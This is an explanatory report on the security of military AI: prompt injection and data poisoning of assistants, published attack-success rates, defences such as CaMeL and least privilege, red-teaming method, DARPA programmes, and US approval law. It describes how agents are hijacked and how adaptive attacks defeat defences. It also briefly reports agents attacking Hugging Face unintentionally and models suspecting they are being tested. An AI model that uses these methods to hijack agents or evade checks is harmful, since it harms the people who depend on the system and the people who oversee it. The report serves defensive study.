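
An enemy can also mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions, by adding false posts to the material it reads. For example, if 20 genuine posts correctly place an armoured column on the northern road and 10 place it on the southern road, the enemy can add 30 false posts that place it on the southern road. An assistant that reports the majority view will then be wrong, because 40 of the 60 posts give the southern road, even though it did exactly what the analyst asked. Defences against prompt injection don't help here because the false posts contain no instructions to detect.

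Evidence is mixed on how often chatbots repeat online disinformation. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites 33 percent of the time. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a rate of only about 5 percent, mostly on questions with little other material online. Military questions are often of this kind, because few independent sources describe a place such as a village on the front line, and a handful of false reports can outnumber them.

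Intelligence services had this problem long before AI. Their analysts group reports by origin so that 30 posts from one source count once, and this method still helps. An assistant can help with the grouping and attach a source to each claim, but someone still has to judge whether accounts that look separate are independent.

### What tests of current defences found

Testers measure resistance to prompt injection by hiding hostile instructions in material that an agent handles and counting how often the agent follows them. AI companies publish many of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

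A prompt-injection attack is direct when the user tries to override the developer's rules, and indirect when the instructions arrive in an email, web page, file or tool response. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures for GPT-5.6 Sol from August 2026. VentureBeat covers the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) summarises the June system card for Claude Fable 5.

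| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, first attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 2.09% |
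| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 0.41% |

Whether an attack succeeds depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones, and the planted report is an indirect attack. Opus 4.6 withstood every attempt in coding but failed in most cases in another setting, so a ministry that reads only the coding result would badly misjudge an agent that clicks through web pages.

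These figures are not suitable for ranking the models, and outside benchmarks are better for comparison. The newer Opus 4.8 has a worse coding result than Opus 4.6, probably because the attacks had improved. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Newer models have since replaced several of these, but a better score on injection tests does not show that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same warning about its tests of the model's conduct, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

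Google's Gemini is the most relevant model family for the agents that Pentagon staff build, because it powers the tool they use to build them. Google's researchers reported in 2025 that more capable Gemini models were not automatically harder to hijack, and that training on attacks helped but did not make the model immune.

Resistance to malicious instructions can vary widely between suppliers. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and stole login details. Independent replication would be useful because the US government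 wants American models to win customers abroad, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. DeepSeek has since released newer models.

### How a low rate adds up

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. At the 3.77 percent measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 98 percent.

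Repeated attempts also reduce the advantage of a more resistant model. Suppose an attack works 1 percent of the time on one agent and 12 percent of the time on another, the same ratio as in the DeepSeek comparison. After 10 attempts, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of having succeeded at least once against the first agent and a 72 percent chance against the second. After 500 attempts, both chances are above 99 percent.

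Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. With a 17.8 percent success rate per attempt, independent attempts would have reached 79 percent after eight tries, but the actual rate was still just under 79 percent after 200. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and never succeeded in about a fifth of them. The formula overstates the attacker's chances in such a case. It can understate them when the attacker learns from each failure, and DARPA expects hostile AI systems to do this by sending thousands of probes a second. The enemy who left the laptop can't learn this way because they receive no response.

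A published attack success rate is hard to use without knowing what it measures. If Fable 5's 0.41 percent is a rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed 56 percent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded within 200 attempts, the model is far safer.

### Filters and training

The simplest defence is a filter, usually a smaller model that reads each document first and blocks any that seems to contain instructions. Filtering is unusually difficult with military documents because the orders, manuals and checklists that an intelligence assistant is supposed to read consist largely of instructions.

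Because hostile documents are rare, even a good filter mostly raises false alarms. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and the filter catches 90 percent of hostile documents but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Staff would check about 110 harmless documents for each hostile one they found, and many would soon stop checking carefully.

Developers can also train the model on attacks, as in adversarial training for vision. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which trains by self-play and is rewarded when it finds an attack that works. It can produce far more attacks than a human team, which helps developers fix weaknesses before release. GPT-Red has a low success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is weaker evidence that the model would resist attackers who use methods GPT-Red never discovers.

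Published defences of both kinds have done badly against attacks designed to defeat them. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and attacks devised by people, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original tests had used attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested, as had the tests of the vision defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018. Filters and training still stop careless attackers and make skilled ones work harder, but a force should not treat either as sufficient reason to give an agent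 dangerous abilities.

### Separating commands from data

A different approach limits what a model can do if hostile text fools it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models and an ordinary program that runs between them.

Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of the 40 reports to be sent to the brigade's planning officer. CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

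1. The first model reads only the analyst's request. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised and sends the result to the planning officer.
2. The second model reads the reports and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can only hand back text.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every piece of data with its origin and with the people allowed to read it.
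4. Before anything leaves, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules, such as one that the recipient must come from the analyst's request.

The planted passage reaches only the second model, and it cannot add a step to the program or change the recipient because the first model wrote the program before anyone opened the reports. This protection does not depend on either model detecting an attack, so cleverer wording does not defeat it. The labels also suit classified work because the interpreter can mark anything that draws on a secret report as secret and block its release to a lower classification level.

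The passage can still corrupt the summary, however, and the planning officer will then receive a false account of the crossing even though every action was permitted. CaMeL protects actions, but other methods are needed to check whether the content is true. It also does not suit tasks in which the next step depends on what a document contains, such as "deal with whatever this email asks for". Someone has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the analyst will face constant requests for permission.

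In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. For a headquarters short of computing power, the extra tokens may be a bigger problem than the lower completion rate.

### Permissions, approval and logs

Least privilege means giving each agent only the files and tools that its job requires. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists it first among ten principles for managing agents. It requires no advance in AI, and it works even when a prompt injection succeeds, because an agent without a tool for sending messages cannot send any, whatever it reads. But every permission people withhold leaves them with some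 of the work they built the agent to do.

Human approval can stop a harmful action at the last moment, but only if the person is paying attention. A user who gets 200 approval requests a day from an agent, and takes ten seconds on each, spends more than half an hour answering them and will probably begin to approve by reflex. DARPA fears that checking every action in advance would cause too much delay, so it suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing a sample of the rest. The approval screen should also take its details from the software that will carry out the action, because a hijacked agent that writes the description itself can make a theft look like routine filing.

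If an agent logs everything it reads and does, investigators can trace a leak back to the planted report and look for other agents that read it. But the cause may lie thousands of steps before the damage, so DARPA wants better tools for tracing long sequences of actions. The agent must also not be able to edit its own log.

### Agents that staff have built

These defences are easiest to apply when there are few agents and their owners are experts, but the Pentagon has a great many agents owned by amateurs. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) covers the first five weeks of the tool used to build them. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One, later put the total at more than half a million, though Google supplies the tool and the figure is its own. An idle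 agent does no harm, but if it keeps its permissions, it remains a risk for whoever starts it next.

The Department of War advertised the tool partly by saying that its agents can take in various data sources and that staff can immediately share agents with their teams. Hostile text can enter through those data sources, and sharing an agent spreads any mistake in its permissions to colleagues who never checked them.

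A rough calculation gives an idea of the exposure. In those first weeks, staff ran 1.1 million sessions. Suppose that one session in 10,000 involved a hostile document, and that the attack worked as often as indirect attacks did on GPT-5.6 Sol:

1,100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0377 ≈ 4 hijacked sessions

Four is not many, and an agent that only drafts after-action reports could do little damage in any of them. An agent with access to personnel files and email could do much more damage, even on an unclassified network. The hijacked agents' permissions therefore matter more than the exact rate, and there is no public count of agents with such access. In September, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents.

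### Agents that defend the Army's networks

Under a pilot programme called Project Griffin, the US Army is building agents with far more power. They will read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders faster than people can. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists changing firewalls and repairing software flaws among their actions. More than 100 companies applied. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for work worth $2.6 million in total, according to Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

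Officials worry that the agents will enlarge the attack surface, the set of points where an enemy can try to get in. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told companies at a conference that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that Sok called the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a "reality check". Nobody had intended that attack, and Sok asked the audience to imagine what an adversary could do on purpose.

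Network sensors record what intruders do, so a log may contain a file name, web request or username that an intruder typed. An agent that reads logs therefore routinely reads hostile text. An intruder might use this text to hijack the agent and make it overlook a break-in or block the Army's own traffic.

The Army's requirements address several of these dangers. The system must keep a complete record of every action, tell real threats from false alarms, and operate on a zero-trust model, which assumes that an enemy is already inside the network. Administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before it acts, halt pending actions within seconds with a master kill switch, and undo commands the agents have triggered. These controls are sensible, but the kill switch works only if someone notices the problem in time. The undo function can restore a firewall rule, but it cannot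 take back files an intruder copied while the rule was off. A high confidence threshold reduces wrong actions but also slows the response, and speed was the reason for using agents.

Army Cyber Command already runs AI agents on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April with about a dozen people, trains the agents in an isolated environment, then lets them onto the network under human supervision. It has planned an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, told a conference in October that the agents have narrow permissions and that so far none had strayed (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The task force loosens the restrictions as the agents learn.

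Giving an agent narrow permissions at first follows the principle of least privilege. The agent's record is weak grounds for loosening them unless that record includes deliberate attacks. Months of good conduct on ordinary tasks are little evidence of how the agent will react to a log entry that an enemy wrote to hijack it. Even if 300 independent attempts to hijack an agent all failed, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate was below about 1 percent. At a 1 percent rate, an enemy who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

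## Testing military AI against an enemy who adapts

If 300 hijacking attempts all fail, a short calculation puts the success rate below about 1 percent. The same calculation works for any system, including a drone that looks for tanks. But it depends on an assumption about the test conditions, and an enemy can make that assumption false.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. Its chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. For 300 trials:

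(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 percent, because a higher rate would be unlikely to produce 300 clean trials. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same limit, so showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials instead of 300 to support the 1 percent claim.

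A unit that flies four test sorties a day needs 75 days for 300 trials. If it retrains its model every four weeks, it has time for only 112 trials, and even if none fail, they can show only that the failure rate is below 2.6 percent. The trials must also be independent. Three hundred pictures from ten flights over the same field are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 26 percent.

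All these figures hold only if conditions in the field resemble those in the test. Suppose a detector finds every tank except those parked against a wall with a tarpaulin over the turret. If one test scene in 1,000 looks like this, 300 random trials have a 74 percent chance of including none. The testers then report a failure rate below 1 percent, correctly, since the true rate is 0.1 percent. If the enemy discovers the weakness and parks 40 percent of its tanks this way, the same detector will miss 40 percent of the enemy's tanks.

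In 3,000 random trials, the testers would probably encounter the tarpaulin, but a single missed tank would look like bad luck. They also can't test every combination of conditions. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, six terrains, ten vehicle types, eight headings and five distances already make 48,000 combinations, without counting the ways an enemy could paint a vehicle. The Pentagon office that oversees testing during development concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components.

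Older measures of technological maturity don't help much. The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels, designed mainly for hardware. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They expect some AI systems to need thousands of simulated sorties. Simulation makes that many sorties practical, but it covers only the conditions its designers thought of.

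### Testing by attack

Red-teaming replaces the random sample with a search for failures. For the tank detector, a thorough test might run like this:

1. The red team writes down the claim it will try to break and the enemy it will imitate. The claim is that the detector finds at least nine tanks in ten at one kilometre, and the enemy is a tank crew with paint, boards and nets. Owotogbe and colleagues call such a statement a robustness claim, and want it to name the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark.
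2. The team decides what its attackers may see. One group knows only what the manufacturer advertises, another can send pictures to the detector, and a third has the weights. Comparing their results shows how much protection the force would lose if the enemy captured a drone. A fourth group might also get the code, training data and internal test reports, as a spy at the contractor would.
3. The team sets an attack budget, such as three people, 20 days, 10,000 queries and as much paint as a crew can apply in an hour. It reports results at several budgets, because resistance to a first attempt can be a poor guide to resistance by the 200th, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.
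4. Before the first attack, the team fixes its measure of success. A tank missed in one video frame matters little if the drone finds it a second later, so the team counts approaches in which the drone never locks on. It also flies against tanks in ordinary paint, to separate the effect of the attack from that of distance and bad light.
5. The developers repair what the team found, and the team attacks again with methods designed to defeat the repair. It keeps some of its successful attacks secret from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to recognise those examples and little else. It also repeats the ordinary accuracy test, since a repair can make the model worse at its normal job.

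Averaging test results across attacks can obscure a serious weakness. Suppose three paint patterns each hide the tank in a different 20 percent of scenes. The average success rate is 20 percent, but an enemy who can tell which pattern suits which scene can hide the tank in 60 percent of them. A scene should therefore count as a failure if any attack works in it.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and developers can reproduce the attack. If a red team finds no weakness, the result applies only to that team's people, access and budget. The 1 percent calculation doesn't apply in this case, because a red team's attempts are not a random sample of what the enemy will try.

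Two teams searching separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses first.

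Neither the Pentagon's manual for testing AI nor the 2026 US defence act requires adversarial red-teaming as a phase of model testing, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). Security requirements are handled separately from this testing. A model can therefore pass its operational tests, including tests on unfamiliar inputs, and still fail against a deliberate attack.

### What an update does to earlier results

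Retraining shifts the weights throughout a model, so its errors change too. The new version may find a tank under a tarpaulin but miss another tank that the old version found. A system that was ready when a force deployed it can become "un-ready", as Browne and Bailey put it.

Earlier results do not lose all their value. If the new version fails in a scene, either the old version failed there too or the two versions gave different answers. So:

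new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of scenes where the versions differ

Suppose testers estimate from 300 error-free trials that the old version's error rate is below 1 percent, and the old and retrained versions disagree on 2 percent of a large set of new pictures. The retrained version's error rate should then be below about 3 percent. Testers only compare the two versions' answers, so they don't need to label the new pictures, and a force could run this check overnight after every retraining.

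The shortcut does not work against an enemy, who will search for weaknesses among the 2 percent. Replaying last month's attacks may even mislead testers, because patches tend to work less well on a detector they were not designed for, so almost any new detector will look more robust against old patches. The red team has to design new ones. It can still reuse its threat model, test scenes and attack software, along with results for parts the update did not change, such as a rule that stops an agent from sending messages outside.

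The more often a force updates its AI, the more often it must retest it. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) write that forces buy hardware over decades, patch its software over weeks and may update its AI models within hours. They want incremental certification, in which approval of a new version builds on the evidence for the last one, but expect that demonstrating it will take until 2027 to 2029. The Pentagon already wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release.

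Some developers want to go further and let models learn continuously from incoming data. In its June 2026 AI Forge agenda, DARPA argues that the operational benefits outweigh the risks because periodic retraining is often too slow. A model that learns continuously has no fixed version to test, and an enemy could corrupt it gradually through the data it learns from. DARPA is therefore asking for ways to distinguish planted data from natural change and to remove the planted data's effects without retraining from scratch. A red team would have to attack the learning process, for example by feeding the model planted data for a week and measuring how far it drifts.

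### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's first large programme on the subject was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019. It aimed to explain mathematically why models are easy to fool, to build defences against whole classes of attack, and to test those defences fairly. Its researchers released a platform for running the same attack scenarios against different defences, a library of attacks and defences, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. In 2024 DARPA passed the technology to the Pentagon's AI office. Nobody has yet found a defence that guarantees robustness against deception in general.

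GARD concentrated on models and did not address how attacks affect a complete weapon in the field. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, researchers had typically tested patches, poisoning and model theft in "relatively pristine" controlled conditions, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA started SABER in 2025 to build an AI red team as an example for others and try it on existing military systems.

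Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, described its design to prospective bidders in a presentation of the same name (Bastian, 2025). He wants the team to combine physical tricks, adversarial attacks on models, computer intrusion and electronic warfare such as jamming. For instance, an attacker might jam a drone's control link so that it has to rely on its AI, then deceive the AI with a pattern on the ground. The programme excludes attacks that merely crash the computer, because ordinary cyber testers already look for those.

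DARPA's SABER plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, a driverless ground vehicle crosses rough terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the other, a small drone that uses AI to withstand jamming flies reconnaissance or strike missions while the red team tries to make them fail. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and laser ranging, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA told bidders in its SABER *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that the red team must consider effects on several sensors, and that it would receive different amounts of information about each system so that DARPA could measure how much access matters.

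DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness, R, with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both converted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. In each exercise, the first experiment takes place after one month and sets a baseline. Later experiments take place after three, six and nine months, with targets 10, 20 and 40 percent above that baseline.

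Suppose that P, T and C have equal weights, and that the first attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, while T is 0.6 and C is 0.4. Their average is 0.5 and R is 2. The team could reach the final target of 2.8 without slowing the vehicle any further, by making the attack 43 percent quicker and cheaper to produce. That improvement is useful to know about because cheap attacks are more likely in war, but a commander deciding whether to send the vehicle out needs to see P separately.

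The presentation defines P for the drone exercise as the mission failure rate divided by the success rate, so a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the team's score. DARPA presumably means to compare success rates with and without the attack instead.

These targets date from March 2025, before the exercises began. Part of the programme is classified, so the most useful results may never become public. Bastian also said that the Pentagon then had no test range for combined attacks of this kind and that none of its organisations had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, gaps that a single red team cannot fill.

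### Benchmarks and a common harness

Results from different red teams are hard to compare. Owotogbe and colleagues found that robustness studies vary in the attacks they use, the severity of those attacks, the datasets, the measures and the pass marks. An official choosing between two detectors may therefore have reports from two different kinds of test.

In the adversarial-robustness part of AI Forge, DARPA calls for benchmarks credible enough to support decisions on certification and deployment. It wants a shared classification of attacks, uniform measures of performance under adaptive attack, realistic threat models, and ways to turn red-team findings into standard tests that others can repeat. The agenda takes its standards of credibility, including repeatability, from cybersecurity.

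Anyone can repeat a fixed set of attacks exactly, but developers will learn to defeat those attacks and the enemy will use different ones. One solution is to standardise the procedure instead of the attacks. Every detector would face a team of the same size, with the same access and number of days, and each team could invent its own methods. The results would vary with the skill of the team, so at least two teams should test each important system.

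On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT, that could test many models quickly. A harness is software that gives different models the same tasks under the same conditions and scores the answers. The solicitation, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), asks for "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic assessment of any AI system". The harness has to run on ordinary networks, classified clouds and computers with no outside connection, and it should take in and test new models automatically.

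It also has to simulate damaged networks and test whether people and AI together "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", according to the requirement quoted in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). This comparison matters for security too. An attack that lowers the AI's accuracy from 95 to 60 percent, for example, does modest damage if analysts catch most of the errors. But if they trust the AI and stop checking, the team may do worse than people working without it.

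The solicitation also requires automated red-teaming, "including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Rerunning a stored collection of attacks is a good way to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness, but *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that it is a poor measure of resistance to an enemy who adapts. Automated testing should therefore supplement a human red team. The collection would also need guarding as closely as model weights, because a thief would learn which attacks the Pentagon can recognise and which of them still work.

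A shared test gives vendors a reason to train their models on its questions, and the solicitation calls for "gaming resistance". The government can keep the questions secret and run the tests on its own computers, but it also has to replace questions regularly because staff and contractors will see them. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that current models often suspect they are being tested.

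### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

More testing will require more staff, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the office that oversees operational testing, the most realistic kind. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in the hands of ordinary troops, and reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. It also wrote the Pentagon's manual for testing AI. A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

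Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons and wasted resources. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test teams, so testing would continue. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, roughly four-fifths of the office's annual cost, which CBS News put at about $377 million. Because the office would lose only half of its staff, much of the saving would come from cutting outside expertise, including that of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre.

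William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon weapons buying, thought the services' own testers would struggle to replace what the central test office lost in the cuts. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the Air Force's test centre may lack the clout to get a fault repaired, whereas Congress and the press read the central office's annual report. He described the contractors as "people you can't just grab off the street". Replacing such people seems especially hard in AI red-teaming, where experienced people are scarce and technology companies also want them.

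Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the Pentagon had shown no sign of assessing the risks of cutting its testing office. *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025), released by Warren's office, warned that $74.5 billion of spending might go without oversight. In their letter, they wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress on 5 August 2025 that the testing office oversaw 251 programmes, and that two days later its website listed 94 fewer. They also cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned missile shield.

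Even with the shorter list, the workload per person has grown from about 2.7 programmes to 3.4, not counting the contractors who left. The effect on AI testing is harder to establish because the services do most of the testing and public figures do not separate AI from other weapons. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* says the test workforce and infrastructure must keep pace with AI and autonomy.

As a partial remedy, Congress used section 1533 of the 2026 defence act to require the secretary to set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. By June 2027 the team must produce a common framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

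A common framework could save much repeated work. According to Courtney, each service now decides for itself how many trials are enough, which statistics count and which attacks to try. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers are not required to read the Air Force's evidence. Shared rules would let them start from that evidence and focus on salt water, different sensors and what an enemy at sea could do to the data. Courtney objects to the timing, because the framework will arrive after the Pentagon's seven flagship AI projects are well under way.

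## How US law and approval rules require AI security

While the Pentagon works on its common test framework, an AI system already needs the same permission as any other military computer system. Before it may run, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate, formally accepting the remaining security risk. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply this process to AI. The guide is advice that officials can adapt, but a separate Pentagon instruction requires the authorization. Congress and the White House have since ordered more specific rules, and several of the deadlines have passed.

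### One system on its way to approval

Suppose a brigade headquarters wants a vehicle detector to search its drone video and mark what it finds on a map for analysts. Under the guide, the server that runs the detector and the server's network need the authorization. The detector does not need its own, but a security assessment of it goes into the same file.

The system's owners first categorise it by rating the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, each as low, moderate or high. They might rate confidentiality as moderate because the video is sensitive, and integrity as high because a false mark could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle. Availability might be moderate, since analysts could watch the video themselves if the server failed. The ratings determine the starting list of safeguards, known as controls. If the owners argued that analysts check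 every mark, they could rate integrity as moderate and start with a shorter list.

The controls come from a general government catalogue for computer systems. The guide lists those most relevant to AI, with about 200 for the development phase alone. Owners choose among them and record their reasons. The table shows six of these controls.

| Control | Purpose | Use in this system |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Record where components and data came from | Shows who supplied and labelled the training pictures |
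| SI-7, integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to software and data | Checks the model file before the server loads it |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give people and programs only the access they need | Lets analysts see the marks but not replace the model |
| SI-10, input validation | Check that inputs have the expected form | Stops a malformed video file |
| CA-8, penetration testing | Have testers attack the system | Testers try to reach the model file or insert false video |
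| SI-4, monitoring | Look for attacks and unusual activity | Alerts staff if detections suddenly drop |

Most of these controls protect the computer better than they protect the accuracy of the model's output. If a lorry carries a patterned board on its roof to fool the model, the video file showing it is still valid, so ordinary input validation accepts it. A system owner could interpret SI-10 more broadly and add a program that looks for such patches, but the guide does not require this. The guide's tables also omit the catalogue's optional addition for red-team exercises, and they list penetration testing only for development, not for when the system is in use.

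An assessor then checks whether the chosen controls work, partly by scanning for flaws on a public list of known software vulnerabilities. A backdoor in the detector's weights has no entry on that list, so the scan cannot show whether the model has one. The guide also calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions, but it sets no standard for the model's accuracy and says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much security evidence is enough.

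Suppose the assessor reports two serious findings. The server lacks a software update, and patterned boards hide 60 percent of vehicles from the detector. Administrators install the update, and engineers rerun the detector's tests in case the update has affected it. Retraining the detector against the boards would take two months, but the brigade leaves in three weeks. The owners therefore enter the weakness in a plan of action and milestones, a list of unsolved problems and the deadlines for solving them.

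The file now goes to the authorizing official, who can approve the system, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as requiring analysts to check a sample of the video by eye. The official may approve a system with a serious unsolved problem if the file contains a written justification. Authorizing officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, although they should consider its test results. So if the assessor classifies the patterned boards as an accuracy problem instead of a security problem, the official has less reason to delay the system because of them.

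### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Each organisation in the department sets its own risk tolerance, so the Army could approve the detector and the Marine Corps reject it on the same evidence. This makes some sense, because a unit in combat gains more from the detector than a training school does and can reasonably accept more risk.

Risks that officials accept separately add up when systems share a network. Suppose 20 connected systems each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of letting an intruder in, a risk many officials would accept for a single system. The chance that an intruder gets in through at least one of them in a given year is about 64 percent, by the same formula as for repeated attacks on an agent.

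Under the guide, the owners of connected systems should agree on security requirements for the connection. Department-wide committees also oversee cybersecurity risk. But each official signs the approval for only one of the 20 systems.

After approval, staff must keep scanning the system and review its controls at least once a year. In some cases, an official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all, with a written justification. A new model in an approved system typically doesn't need a new authorization. The security team assesses the model, and the official decides whether the risk has changed enough to reconsider the existing authorization. If an authorization lasts three years and developers retrain the detector every four weeks, one authorization could cover 39 versions. A force at war needs to update models at roughly this speed, but the quick assessment of each version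 must then catch whatever a full review would have caught.

The Pentagon hopes to move to continuous authorization, in which constant monitoring and active defence replace periodic reviews. When it published the guide in July 2025, it had not yet defined what an AI system must do to qualify. The current process ensures that an authorized official has considered and formally accepted the known risks, but it doesn't set a minimum level of adversarial robustness.

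### The threats Congress named in section 1512

Congress addressed AI security directly in the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many meant to speed up adoption.

In U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lawmakers gave the defense secretary 180 days to produce and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI across the whole department. The policy must cover seven threats by name:

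- model files that run hidden instructions when someone opens them
- tampering with models
- leaks of data
- prompt injection
- model extraction, for instance by distillation
- jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its own rules
- attacks through the supply chain

The list does not name evasion, so the section covers the patches and decoys that fool target-recognition systems only if the Pentagon interprets the more general demand for "resilience" against corruption and manipulation to include them. The word "including" before the list allows that reading. But the named threats fit chatbots and agents better than they fit a drone's camera, and a policy that covered only those seven would satisfy much of the section without addressing the brigade's problem with patterned boards.

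The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and require training so that staff can recognise attacks specific to AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) separately orders the department to add AI to its cybersecurity training within a year, by 18 December 2026.

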